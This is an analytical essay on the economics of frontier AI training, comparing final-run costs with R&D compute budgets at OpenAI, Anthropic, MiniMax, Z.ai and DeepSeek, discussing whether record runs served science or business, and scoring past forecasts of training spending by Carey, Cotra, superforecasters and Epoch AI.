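The R&D spending figures for MiniMax and Z.ai come from the companies' share prospectuses. Denain and Wu estimate the cost of the final runs by converting each released model's training compute into dollars. They count a base model only once, even if the company also released a fine-tuned version of it. Because a developer pays for a model's research before releasing it, they compare each year of spending with the models released in the year starting one quarter later. For instance, they compare MiniMax's spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with its 2025 releases.

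A delay of one quarter may be too short, since GPT-4.5 came out about five months after its training probably ended. When budgets are growing quickly, a longer delay would match each run with an earlier, smaller budget and so raise its share.

To allow for unknown inputs, Denain and Wu ran a simulation with 50,000 rounds. Each round draws a utilisation, a chip price and, for models with little published information, a training compute at random from plausible ranges, then adds up the cost of the company's runs. Within a round, every model gets the same chip price and basic utilisation, because these depend mostly on market conditions and the period. Separate draws for each model would make the resulting range too narrow, because high and low values would partly cancel out.

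MiniMax's share depends heavily on one model, the video generator Hailuo 02. Its final run could have cost between $5 million and $51 million, with a middle estimate of $18 million. Denain and Wu consider this reasonable because the Hailuo products brought in about a third of MiniMax's 2025 revenue, but revenue is weak evidence of training cost. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%. That is too low for the company's other models, because the R&D total still includes whatever MiniMax spent on Hailuo research.

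The R&D totals also have problems. In a separate breakdown of company spending, Epoch AI puts MiniMax's R&D compute at $142 million for the first nine months of 2025, so the total for any twelve months that include that period must be at least that large. If MiniMax spent at the same monthly rate throughout, its twelve-month total was about $189 million, and final runs took 17% of it instead of 22.6%. The same breakdown puts Z.ai's spending at $183 million in the first half of 2025, which leaves only $33 million for the previous half-year. Spending may have jumped that much, but more likely one of the totals is wrong or the two analyses use different counting methods. Z.ai's total also covers only computing bought from outside suppliers and excludes its own hardware. Correcting either problem would probably lower the shares.

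The OpenAI share depends on two uncertain figures, the R&D compute budget and the cost of GPT-4.5. The budget comes from documents that investors saw in September 2024, so the last quarter was a projection. The research part was also a guess. The reports gave $1 billion a year as a cost spread over "multiple years", and Epoch AI assumed two, for a total of $2 billion. With three years, R&D compute would be $6 billion and the final runs' share 8%. GPT-4.5's cost affects the share more. Final runs took about 6% of R&D compute if GPT-4.5 cost $200 million, the low end of its 80% range, and 17% if it cost $750 million, the high end.

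These are all shares of spending, and a final run's share of computation is probably higher. Experiments waste more chip time than a carefully planned final run because jobs fail, researchers stop to debug them, and chips sit idle between runs. If a final run takes 10% of the money at 35% utilisation and everything else runs at 15%, the final run does about 21% of the arithmetic, which is still a minority. Someone estimating R&D compute in FLOP from a dollar share could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

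### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

In its December 2024 technical report on the V3 model, the Chinese company DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at $5.576 million. Many readers took this for the full cost of building a leading AI model. In January 2025 the company released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and the figure spread with news of the release. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value on January 27, as investors wondered whether AI developers needed so many chips.

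In September 2025, DeepSeek's paper on R1 in Nature gave an even smaller figure of $294,000. This covers only the reinforcement learning and related work that turned V3 into R1. Both papers multiply chip-hours on Nvidia's H800 by an assumed rent of $2 an hour:

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: training on long documents | 119,000 | $238,000 |
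| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero, a trial version that learned by reinforcement learning alone | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1, including the creation of its training examples | 46,000 | $92,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

So R1 cost about $5.9 million in final-run computing, twenty times the figure in the Nature paper. DeepSeek had stated in the V3 technical report that the V3 figure excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. The figure also leaves out staff and the price of the machines. V3 trained on 2,048 H800s, which would cost over $120 million at $60,000 each, the installed price used earlier for an H100.

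SemiAnalysis, an outside research firm, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, that its servers had cost around $1.6 billion, and that operating them cost another $944 million. By these estimates, a company would need far more than $6 million to match DeepSeek. But the totals are no better than the $6 million figure as a measure of what V3 or R1 cost, because they cover years of use, many models, and hardware that DeepSeek shared with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded it.

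The $5.576 million figure is believable. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule of six gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Completing that in 2.66 million chip-hours requires 35% of the H800's ordinary peak speed, which is normal. A fair comparison is with other final runs at the same rental price. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 11 times as many chip-hours as V3, and GPT-4.5 cost about 70 times as much. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in January 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. DeepSeek's run was therefore several times cheaper than comparable American ones, which is impressive. Claims that it was hundreds of times cheaper came from comparing one company's run with another company's whole budget.

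### One run against a company's budget

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The recent figures come from the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which describes its plan to sell shares to the public. Anthropic filed the statement on October 26 and updated it a week later.

Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Other accounts of the filing give quarterly figures, or enough to calculate them. The cost was $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*) and rose by 77% in the third, according to the amended filing (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026, *Anthropic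 Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*). At the start of 2025, Anthropic had revenue of $376 million and spent $2.51 on compute per dollar of revenue (Parekh, 2026, *AI*).

The last column shows how long Anthropic's total spending on computing would have taken to reach $490 million, the estimated cost of xAI's Grok 4 run.

| Period | Anthropic's compute cost | Average per day | Days to spend $490 million |
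|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $433 million | $1.2 million | 413 |
| First quarter of 2025 | $0.94 billion | $10 million | 47 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $1.4 billion | $15 million | 32 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $3.4 billion | $38 million | 13 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $5.6 billion | $61 million | 8 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $9.8 billion | $107 million | 5 |

In 2023 a run of that size would have cost more than Anthropic's whole computing budget for the year. By the summer of 2026 it would have cost less than the company spent on computing in a week. Between those dates Anthropic's compute costs grew a little over fourfold a year, while the cost of the industry's largest runs grew about 2.5-fold.

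Part of the latest jump came from higher prices. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing contracts in the third quarter, about half of its total compute spending, and paid significantly more than for similar capacity under its long contracts. Compute made up about 56% of the quarter's operating expenses, which Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, puts at $17.5 billion.

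The expense will also become harder to compare from year to year. Until recently, Anthropic mostly bought computing as a service from cloud companies and recorded the cost as the capacity became available. It is now leasing equipment directly, including through $161 billion of five-year leases with the chip company Broadcom. Strauss and O'Reilly explain that accountants treat such leases more like an investment.

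OpenAI's budget is larger. In 2024 it spent about $6.8 billion on computing, counting $5 billion for R&D and $1.8 billion for serving users. This excludes what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products. For 2025, Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites leaked accounts showing total costs of $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing. For 2026, OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing. GPT-4.5's final run cost about 6% of the 2024 computing total. Pretraining GPT-6 Astra, at very roughly $0.65–2.2 billion, would be between 1 and 4% of the 2026 plan.

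### How much of Anthropic's computing is training?

Anthropic's filing lists compute expense as a single total, without showing how much went into training or research. The best available split is for 2025. Epoch AI used figures that The Information reported that December, shortly before the accounts closed, and compared them with the prospectuses of the two Chinese companies.

| Share of operating expenses | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
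|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | 42% ($4.1 billion) | 45% ($142 million) | 59% ($183 million) |
| Inference | 28% ($2.7 billion) | 12% ($38 million) | 3% ($9 million) |
| Staff and everything else | 30% ($2.9 billion) | 43% ($134 million) | 38% ($120 million) |

The Anthropic column is second-hand, and Epoch AI calls it somewhat speculative, but the later filing supports it. The column implies that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on computing for the year. The filing reports $2.3 billion for the first half, which leaves $4.5 billion for the second, or about $2.2 billion a quarter. That falls between the $1.4 billion of the second quarter and the $3.4 billion of early 2026.

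Anthropic's 2025 split between inference and R&D does not hold for 2026. In 2025, it spent about 60 cents on inference for each dollar of revenue. At that rate, its $33.2 billion of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 would have required almost $20 billion of inference, more than the roughly $18.8 billion it spent on all computing. Inference spending must therefore have fallen sharply relative to revenue. The amount left for R&D is unknown. If R&D took half of the computing spending, or about $9.4 billion, a $1 billion training run would have been 11% of R&D computing, similar to OpenAI's share in 2024.

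Final runs account for roughly 10% of total operating expenses at MiniMax and 7% at Z.ai, as estimated by combining the two sets of shares.

### Is the cost of a run still worth measuring?

The cost of a frontier model's final training run greatly understates what it takes to build the model. In 2024, OpenAI spent about ten times as much on R&D compute as on final runs, not counting staff. A new competitor with $400 million could have paid for GPT-4.5's run, but not for the experiments that OpenAI used to learn how to carry it out. Company budgets are also growing faster than the cost of the largest runs. If that continues, run costs will increasingly understate how fast the cost of staying at the frontier is rising.

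R&D budgets are hard to use in place of run costs, though, because there is no good way to divide them among models. Epoch AI lists GPT-4.5, GPT-4o, o3 and the video model Sora Turbo as OpenAI's significant models of the period. Dividing the $5 billion equally among them assigns $1.25 billion to GPT-4.5, while dividing it in proportion to the cost of the final runs assigns it about $4 billion. The second figure is probably too high, since reasoning models like o3 had cheap final runs but needed a lot of new research. Some of the $5 billion also went into work that benefited only later models or no model at all.

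Budgets are also hard to compare between companies. Z.ai's disclosed total leaves out its own hardware, OpenAI's depends on an assumption about accounting, and Anthropic's filing combines the cost of research with the cost of serving customers. Most developers publish no budget. A final run has a beginning and an end, and outsiders can often estimate its chip-hours even when the developer gives no dollar figure. The cost of the final run is also the only measure available on roughly the same basis as far back as AlphaStar and GPT-3.

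The cost of the final run is still the right measure of how spending per run has grown. But it has become a poor guide to what a model costs, and multiplying it by a fixed factor doesn't solve the problem, because the right factor was about 4 at MiniMax and 10 at OpenAI.

### Can followers skip the experiments?

If most of the money goes into finding out what works, a company that already knows should be able to build a similar model for much less. According to Denain and Wu, a follower can pick up ideas from publications and rumours, study how a leading model behaves, or train on that model's output, which is called distillation. Knowing that something is possible also helps, because the follower then has a better idea of where to look. In the extreme case, a company that could copy everything except the final runs would have needed about $500 million instead of $5 billion to match OpenAI's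 2024 models.

This predicts that followers will put a larger share of their R&D compute into final runs. MiniMax fits, with more than twice OpenAI's share. It also had help from distillation. Anthropic has disclosed that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from its Claude models. But Z.ai is also a follower, and its share is close to OpenAI's. Z.ai may have used distillation too, since the testing company Andon Labs found that Z.ai's GLM-5 model often identifies itself as Claude. Denain and Wu give this little weight, because a model could pick up the habit from AI-written text on the web.

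Three companies are too few to settle the question, and MiniMax, the only one that appears to fit the prediction, may not. Its higher share depends on the uncertain cost of a single video model and on an R&D total that conflicts with Epoch AI's other figure. With the nine-month figure scaled up to a year, MiniMax's 17% is no higher than OpenAI's share would be if GPT-4.5 had cost $750 million.

The final runs' share of R&D spending is also only an indirect test of how much a follower saves. A follower could skip most of the leader's experiments and still have a low share, because its final runs are small too or because it spends the savings on its own ideas. It would be more useful to compare the leader's total R&D cost of reaching a given level of ability with a follower's cost of reaching it later. MiniMax and Z.ai each spent less than a twentieth as much as OpenAI on R&D compute, but they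 made different and mostly smaller models, so the gap doesn't measure what they saved by following.

The figures show that neither company came close to skipping the experiments. Even on the lowest estimate, MiniMax spent $3.40 on other R&D computing for every dollar it spent on a final run.

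## Were the costliest runs built for science or for business?

DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero and AlphaStar for science. Since GPT-4, developers have built the record-setting models for business, and GPT-3 and PaLM fall in between. The purpose affects spending forecasts because a research budget limits what a company will pay for knowledge or prestige, while spending for profit can grow with expected sales.

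Developers carry out a scientific demonstration mainly to show that something can be done, with no product planned from the model, and a commercial run mainly to get a model they can sell or build into their products. Outsiders can't see a company's motives, but they can often find out whether it planned a product or sold the model, who paid for the run, and how much the company published.

| Run | Product planned? | Sold or built into a product? | Who paid | What the developer published | Purpose |
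|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | No | No | DeepMind's parent company | Method and results | Science |
| AlphaStar (2019) | No | No | DeepMind's parent company | Method, hardware and results | Science |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Probably | Yes, within months | Investors, mainly Microsoft | Method, size and amount of data | Mixed |
| PaLM (2022) | Unclear | A version, from 2023 | Google | Method, size, data and chip-hours | Mixed |
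| GPT-4 (2023) | Yes | Yes, at release | Investors, mainly Microsoft | Mostly test results | Business |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | Yes | Built into Meta's apps, and free to download | Meta | Nearly everything, including the parameters | Business |
| Grok 4 (2025) | Yes | Yes, at release | Mainly investors | Very little | Business |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Yes | Yes, at release | Customers and investors | Number of chips, but not size or length of run | Business |

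### From StarCraft to ChatGPT

When DeepMind first showed AlphaStar in January 2019, it described the benefits for research. It expected the design to help with other machine learning problems that involve long sequences, such as translation and language modelling (DeepMind, 2019). In October, DeepMind presented the finished system as a first for AI, again without offering a product for sale.

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) suggest that publicity might justify the costs of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaStar. They contrast these systems with GPT-3, which OpenAI turned into a source of income. They date the first unusually large runs to late 2015, starting with AlphaGo, an earlier Go system. Large corporations trained these models, and Sevilla and colleagues presume that bigger budgets let them break from the previous trend.

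Even the demonstrations were only partly open. *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019), a study of attempts to copy DeepMind's AlphaZero, notes that the company described its general algorithms but withheld the full source code. Few outsiders could have afforded to repeat the work even with the code.

OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in a research paper in May 2020, opened the model to selected developers through an online service the next month, and started charging for it that autumn. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calls GPT-3 a niche product that earned OpenAI at most tens of millions of dollars a year. That could have covered the $4.6 million training run, though probably not the company's other costs.

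Google took longer to sell PaLM. It published a detailed paper in April 2022 but did not offer outside developers a version of the model until March 2023, after ChatGPT had become popular. Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG also mixed science and business. The title of its 2021 announcement names the two companies' training software, so the run also served as advertising for their tools and chips.

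Whether the developer had a use for the model in its products is a better guide to a run's purpose than publication alone. Meta published far more about Llama 3.1 than DeepMind did about AlphaStar, but Meta also built its Llama models into an assistant for its own apps. Giving a model away can also be good business for a company that earns its money from advertising.

PaLM, in April 2022, was the last record-setting model released without a product. GPT-4 finished training that August and went on sale in March 2023. OpenAI had committed to the run before ChatGPT, released in November 2022, showed how many people wanted such a product. The company's revenue in 2022 was $28 million, according to You and Bye, well below the $78 million that GPT-4's run cost at rental prices. Its revenue reached an annual rate of $1 billion in 2023, about a year after it committed to the run.

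Spending also grew much faster after the change. Between AlphaGo Zero and PaLM, the cost of the largest run rose by only 8% a year, or 29% if AlphaGo Zero's cost is calculated with the same kind of long-term discount as PaLM's. From PaLM to Grok 4, it rose 3.1-fold a year.

The profit motive may have raised the limit on spending, but the scientific case for larger runs grew stronger at about the same time as the commercial one, so the record of a few runs can't show how much each contributed. GPT-3 gave researchers good evidence that larger language models could do more. DeepMind had no comparable reason to train a StarCraft player a hundred times larger, since AlphaStar already ranked above nearly all human players.

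### Why the purpose matters to a forecaster

Suppose a developer expects a new model to bring in $10 billion before a better one replaces it, and expects to spend half of that on serving users. Ignoring staff and marketing, it can spend up to $5 billion on developing the model without losing money. If a tenth of that goes into the final training run, roughly OpenAI's share in 2024, the run can cost $500 million. If expected sales double, the developer can spend twice as much on the run.

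AlphaStar was a successful demonstration but brought in no sales, so DeepMind's parent company would have had to fund any larger successor with money it could have spent on other projects. A forecaster could estimate the spending limit for a research run from the size of the research budget and how fast it was growing. For a commercial run, the forecaster also needs to predict how much customers will pay for a better model.

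The profit motive can also limit spending. A profit-seeking developer should stop when another dollar of training adds less than a dollar to its expected profits, even if it can afford much more. GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which fits this pattern. A company trying to set a record for its own sake would have had less reason to cut back.

### What Cotra expected in 2020

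Commercial incentives were important in one of the best-known forecasts of AI progress, written while AlphaStar was still a recent record. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated when developers would be able to afford the computation for "transformative AI", meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) covers the amount of computation in its first three parts and its affordability in the fourth. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar) quotes the fourth part's main passages on spending.

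Cotra compared other training runs with AlphaStar, whose training compute she put at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. She guessed that the largest unreleased or proprietary run, perhaps for a language model behind Google Assistant or Google Translate, was already two to eight times larger and had cost $2–8 million, which implies about $1 million for AlphaStar. She thought companies had probably already spent more on a product than DeepMind had spent on AlphaStar, which was published research. GPT-3 used about 2.4 times her figure for AlphaStar's compute, which shows that a run of that size was possible, but her guess about secret models remains unconfirmed.

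She did not think runs had to make money before they could become expensive. She thought there was enough excitement about deep learning for several companies to pay for runs costing a few hundred million dollars, as long as they showed "promising research results and/or very modest value-added". She expected research money to fund much more expensive runs than the history of game-playing systems would suggest.

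For spending above about $1 billion, her argument relied more on profit. She thought the chance to train a transformative model would be "an enormous incentive". To estimate how much more a company would be willing and able to spend, she looked at what the largest technology companies could raise. Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent, each had more than $100 billion in cash, and she thought a company might borrow another 10 to 50% of its market value for a sufficiently promising project. If AI kept improving, she expected these companies to become a larger part of the economy and to attract investment more easily.

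For the very long term, she capped spending on a single run at about 1% of the largest country's GDP, based on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. Neither government project was meant to make a profit, so the highest spending in her forecast doesn't depend on a commercial motive. A government that considered AI vital to national security could pay for a run that no business would.

Cotra also described early commercial uses. TabNine, a 2019 tool, completed programmers' code using a version of GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, and Microsoft had a similar service. She thought models trained on short tasks could automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of economically valuable work, with customer service and coding among the likely candidates.

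She also reasoned from the profit motive. If AlphaStar's compute, or even a few orders of magnitude more, were enough for a transformative model, she would have expected some company to have trained one already, or at least models with a massive economic impact. This assumes that companies quickly notice and pay for profitable runs. GPT-4 took about 150 times AlphaStar's compute by her figure, which would have cost around $290 million in 2020 at GPT-3's cost per FLOP. Several companies could have paid that, but they either didn't see the opportunity or didn't yet know how to use it, so the lack of such products in 2020 was weaker evidence than it seemed.

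In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people made predictions about AI and other risks. According to Hadshar's summary of their arguments, some thought that status might have driven recent spending on large runs and that companies were about to "come to their senses". Others expected spending to rise as AI created more value. Forecasts closed on October 31, a month before ChatGPT appeared. The status argument was reasonable for AlphaGo Zero and AlphaStar, but companies went on to spend more on large runs.

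### Has revenue paid for the runs?

OpenAI's costliest runs have become far more expensive, but their cost has fallen sharply as a share of the company's revenue. The table compares each run's cost at rental prices with the developer's revenue at about the same time. The 2022 revenue is for the full year, and the others are run rates, which extrapolate recent revenue to a year. All the revenue figures come from You and Bye. The early 2025 figure is the combined total for OpenAI and Anthropic minus Anthropic's $1 billion.

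| Run | Cost of the run | Developer's annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, trained in 2022 | $78 million | $28 million in 2022 | About 280% |
| GPT-4.5, released in February 2025 | About $390 million | About $5.5 billion in early 2025 | About 7% |
| Grok 4, released in July 2025 | $490 million | Under $1 billion | More than 49% |
| GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026 | Perhaps $0.65–2.2 billion | Over $40 billion in August 2026 | Roughly 2–5% |

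OpenAI needed investors to pay for GPT-4, but it could have paid for Astra's run with a few weeks' sales. xAI's position was more like OpenAI's in 2022. Its Grok 4 run cost at least six months of xAI's revenue, so it depended on money from people who expected the business to grow. This is similar to the case Cotra described, in which a developer with little income spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a run, although xAI was selling a product.

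Revenue can cover one training run much more easily than all the work behind a model. OpenAI's revenue grew through 2024 and reached an annual rate of $5.5 billion only at the end, so the year's total must have been lower. Subtracting the $1.8 billion it spent on serving users leaves at most $3.7 billion. That upper limit is nearly eight times the $480 million it spent on final runs, but well short of the $5 billion it spent on R&D compute, even before staff pay.

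Anthropic's figures have changed even faster. Its revenue grew 12-fold in 2025 to nearly $4.6 billion, but it still lost more than $8 billion running the business, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026). Computing cost it about $6.8 billion that year, or $1.48 for every dollar of revenue. In the first nine months of 2026, that fell to about 57 cents. Revenue now more than covers computing, but after staff and other expenses, Anthropic still had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter.

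Developers also have to commit money long before a model earns anything. In June 2026 Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said there was "a really big upfront cost to train the models and to serve inference". She guessed that companies at the frontier would need access to capital and that the public market suited them well. PYMNTS's *Anthropic President Says Training Costs Drive AI Companies Toward Public Market* (2026) emphasizes training, but her remark also covers the cost of serving customers. Three days before she spoke, Anthropic had announced that it had confidentially filed draft papers for a share sale, so she had a reason to argue for one.

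According to PYMNTS, Anthropic has promised to spend $518 billion on computing over the next decade and must pay most of this whether or not it uses the capacity. That averages about $52 billion a year, a third more than its annualized computing bill for the third quarter of 2026. If sales disappoint, Anthropic can't cut this spending the way a company might cut a research budget. But it could have spare chips, which would make large training runs cheaper.

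In the loop that You and Bye describe, better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more computing and so for better models. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue rose from an annual rate of $6.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $30 billion a year later and $105 billion by August 2026. Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share, so the total isn't quite consistent, but the growth is too large for this difference to explain.

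That growth could still slow sharply. You and Bye think coding agents may have caused a temporary jump, much as ChatGPT did in 2023. By the end of November, OpenAI's revenue was about $50 billion a year and had barely changed in two months, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). Two months is too short to show that the loop is breaking. But spending based on expected revenue can fall when expectations fall, and investors may lower theirs well before a developer runs out of money.

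### Can a demonstration pay for itself?

A demonstration can bring in money without producing anything to sell, for example by attracting investors and staff. *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* argues that the economic impact of DeepMind's game-playing research justified its cost, and cites a steep rise in Chinese AI investment after AlphaGo's victories. The timing fits that argument but doesn't show how much of the investment AlphaGo caused. Most of the benefit would also have gone to other companies, and those companies gave DeepMind no extra money for a larger run.

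The same study claims that progress in Go helped persuade Google to buy DeepMind for about $500 million in 2014. That looks doubtful, since AlphaGo's first major results came in late 2015. The knowledge DeepMind gained is a better example of an indirect return. DeepMind expected AlphaStar's design to help with language modelling, and reinforcement learning later became a large part of training commercial models, accounting for about half of Grok 4's run. Such knowledge has real value, but how much is hard to predict, and competitors can also use whatever is published.

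Commercial models can also do science. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) shows that its general-purpose models can design new proteins, which is usually done with specialised biology models. These results came from models that were already trained, so the extra spending was mostly on inference. A company no longer needs a separate training run for every scientific demonstration, as DeepMind needed for Go and StarCraft.

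OpenAI can use the same model to attract customers, impress investors and prove theorems, which makes the commercial and scientific purposes harder to separate. The training runs still aren't scientific demonstrations, because the prospect of sales helps pay for them, but scientists benefit from a budget that nobody would have approved for mathematics alone.

Models trained mainly for research remain far cheaper than commercial ones. BLOOM cost about $2 million at rental prices in 2022, and GPT-4, which OpenAI trained the same year, cost about 40 times as much. Olmo 3 cost $2.75 million in 2025, while Grok 4 cost about 180 times that. At $3 per chip-hour, the cost of Olmo 3 would pay for about nine hours of GPT-6 Astra's pretraining. These research runs are in the same price range as AlphaStar, which cost $3.2 million in 2019, while commercial runs have become much more expensive. The comparison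 is partly between poorer and richer organisations, and a company like Google could pay for a much larger scientific run.

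## How well have forecasts done, and how much further can spending rise?

Forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated the cost of the largest training runs. In 2022, a panel of forecasters with strong track records expected the most expensive run of 2024 to cost about a tenth of what it did. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra expected a $1 billion run by 2025, about twice what the largest known run of 2025 cost.

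The table scores the main forecasts. The outcomes are rental-price costs of final runs.

| Forecast | Claim | Reasoning | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carey, July 2018 | OpenAI's trend would mean a $200 billion run by 2023–24, so it had to end | Growth in compute, less the fall in chip prices | The trend broke almost at once; the largest run by mid-2024 cost $191 million |
| Greg Brockman, 2018 | OpenAI's compute trend would last five more years | Existing hardware was good enough | The largest runs less than doubled in nearly three years |
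| Cotra, 2020 | $20 million by the end of 2020, $80 million by the end of 2021 | Fast recent growth | $4.6 million and $6.4 million among known language models |
| Cotra, 2020 | $1 billion by 2025 | Spending doubles every six months | $490 million |
| Tournament superforecasters, October 2022 | $35 million by the end of 2024 | Recent costs and modest growth | About $390 million |
| Epoch AI, early 2023 | $380 million in 2025 | Past growth, with adjustments | $490 million |
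| Dario Amodei, 2024 | Close to $1 billion in 2024, up to $10 billion by 2025 or 2026 | Runs already under way | About $390 million in 2024, $490 million in 2025, perhaps $0.65–2.2 billion in 2026 |
| Cottier and colleagues, 2024 | Over $1 billion by 2027 | Growth of 2.4-fold a year continues | About even odds that GPT-6 Astra has passed it |

### Carey's limit on OpenAI's trend

In 2018 Carey asked how long anyone could afford the growth in compute that OpenAI had just reported. Compute was growing tenfold in slightly less than a year, while the price of computation fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years. He concluded that the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. At that rate, it would grow from $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, including its earlier experiments, to $200 billion in five to six years. Carey took that amount, 1% of US GDP, as the most a government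 might pay.

Companies would reach their spending limit sooner. Amazon and Google each budgeted roughly $20 billion a year for research and development, and a single experiment would cost that much by 2022 or early 2023. Even if special hardware made computation a thousand times cheaper, the trend would last only three or four years longer.

Carey made a small arithmetic error, which makes little difference to his argument. He subtracted the yearly improvement in chip prices from 0.97, the number of years compute took to grow tenfold. He should have subtracted it from 1.03, the number of tenfold increases per year. With the correction, the cost grows tenfold every 1.05 to 1.3 years and reaches $200 billion after 4.5 to 5.5 years.

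Carey was right that the trend had to end, and he presented his dates as upper limits. It ended while the largest run still cost under $10 million at rental prices, less than a thousandth of what he thought a company could pay. Lack of money wasn't the cause, so his spending ceiling remains untested. Brockman's forecast, which he gave to a committee of the US House of Representatives, did much worse. Carey called it bold at the time because, by his numbers, private companies would have dropped out before the five years were up.

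### Cotra's billion-dollar run

Cotra's short-term forecasts were her least accurate. According to Hadshar, she thought it "quite likely" that someone would complete a $20 million run by the end of 2020 and an $80 million run by the end of 2021. The largest known language-model run of 2020 cost a quarter of what she forecast, and the largest of 2021 cost a twelfth. GPT-4, which cost $78 million, came close to her second figure about eight months late. Her forecasts also covered unpublished runs, so a secret run could have proved her right, but none has come to light.

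Her forecast of $1 billion by 2025 was more cautious than those two, since fourfold growth a year from $80 million at the end of 2021 would have passed $1 billion during 2023. The largest known run by 2025 cost about half what she forecast. The gap is slightly wider after inflation, because her $1 billion was in 2020 dollars, worth roughly $1.25 billion in 2025. If Grok 4 cost $800 million, as its training compute might suggest, her forecast was too high by a factor of only 1.6. GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 both exceeded her conservative forecast of $300 million.

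In 2022 Cotra became slightly less confident about the $1 billion run, because technology shares had fallen sharply.

She expected much slower growth after 2025, and worked backwards from what a company could afford in 2040. Given the cash and borrowing power of the largest technology companies, she guessed that a project to train a transformative model could cost hundreds of billions of dollars. She thought the whole project would cost 2 to 10 times as much as the final run, which left about $100 billion for the run. Going from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years requires spending to double every 2.3 years, which she rounded to two years.

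On that path, the largest run of 2026 would cost about $1.4 billion in 2020 dollars. That is within the rough cost range for GPT-6 Astra, so Cotra's forecast may look better now than it did in 2021 or 2025.

### Why the superforecasters were so far off

In the 2022 tournament, just over 30 superforecasters, people who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests, answered the question about training costs. Their median forecast for the cost of the largest run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, and their typical 90% range was $10–70 million. GPT-4.5, which probably finished training in September 2024, cost about eleven times the median. It counts even though OpenAI released it later, because the question included unreleased models.

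The forecast was out of date before the tournament closed. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4, which cost $78 million at rental prices, but had not yet announced it.

Hadshar quotes the teams' reasons. One team wrote that costs had been "stuck in the $10M figure" for several years, which fairly described the published record between AlphaGo Zero and PaLM. Others pointed to cost-cutting at Meta and Google. One team thought a shortage of text would keep models small, and did not expect GPT-4 to be much larger than Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from that year. Developers found far more text than that team expected, and Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on twenty times as many tokens as Google used for PaLM.

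One team also cited Carey's post as evidence that growth couldn't last. But Carey had argued that tenfold growth a year couldn't last, and spending can grow 2.5-fold a year for much longer. At that rate, spending would take almost 11 years to rise from $10 million to $200 billion.

The superforecasters' long-range forecast was even lower. Their medians for 2024 and 2050 imply that spending doubles every 8.4 years, which would put the largest run of 2050 at about $300 million. The industry probably spent more than that on a single run before the end of 2024. Experts in the tournament, most of whom worked on risks other than AI, gave answers about ten times closer to Cotra's.

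The low figures mattered because other forecasts depend on them. When Hadshar put the superforecasters' inputs into Cotra's model, the median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090. Slower spending growth contributed more to this change than any other input.

### The closest forecast

Epoch AI's 2023 cost study contains a simple projection and a more considered one. The simple one started from Minerva's cost of $3.27 million and assumed that costs would keep growing 3.1-fold a year, the rate for all systems. It reached $233 billion in 2032, equal to 1% of US GDP in 2021.

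Ben Cottier, who did the study, did not believe this. After adjusting for likely errors in the cost data and an expected slowdown, he projected that the largest run in 2025 would cost $380 million and that the cost would then grow 1.6-fold a year. This moved the projected date of the $233 billion run to 2040, with a 90% range of 2033 to 2062.

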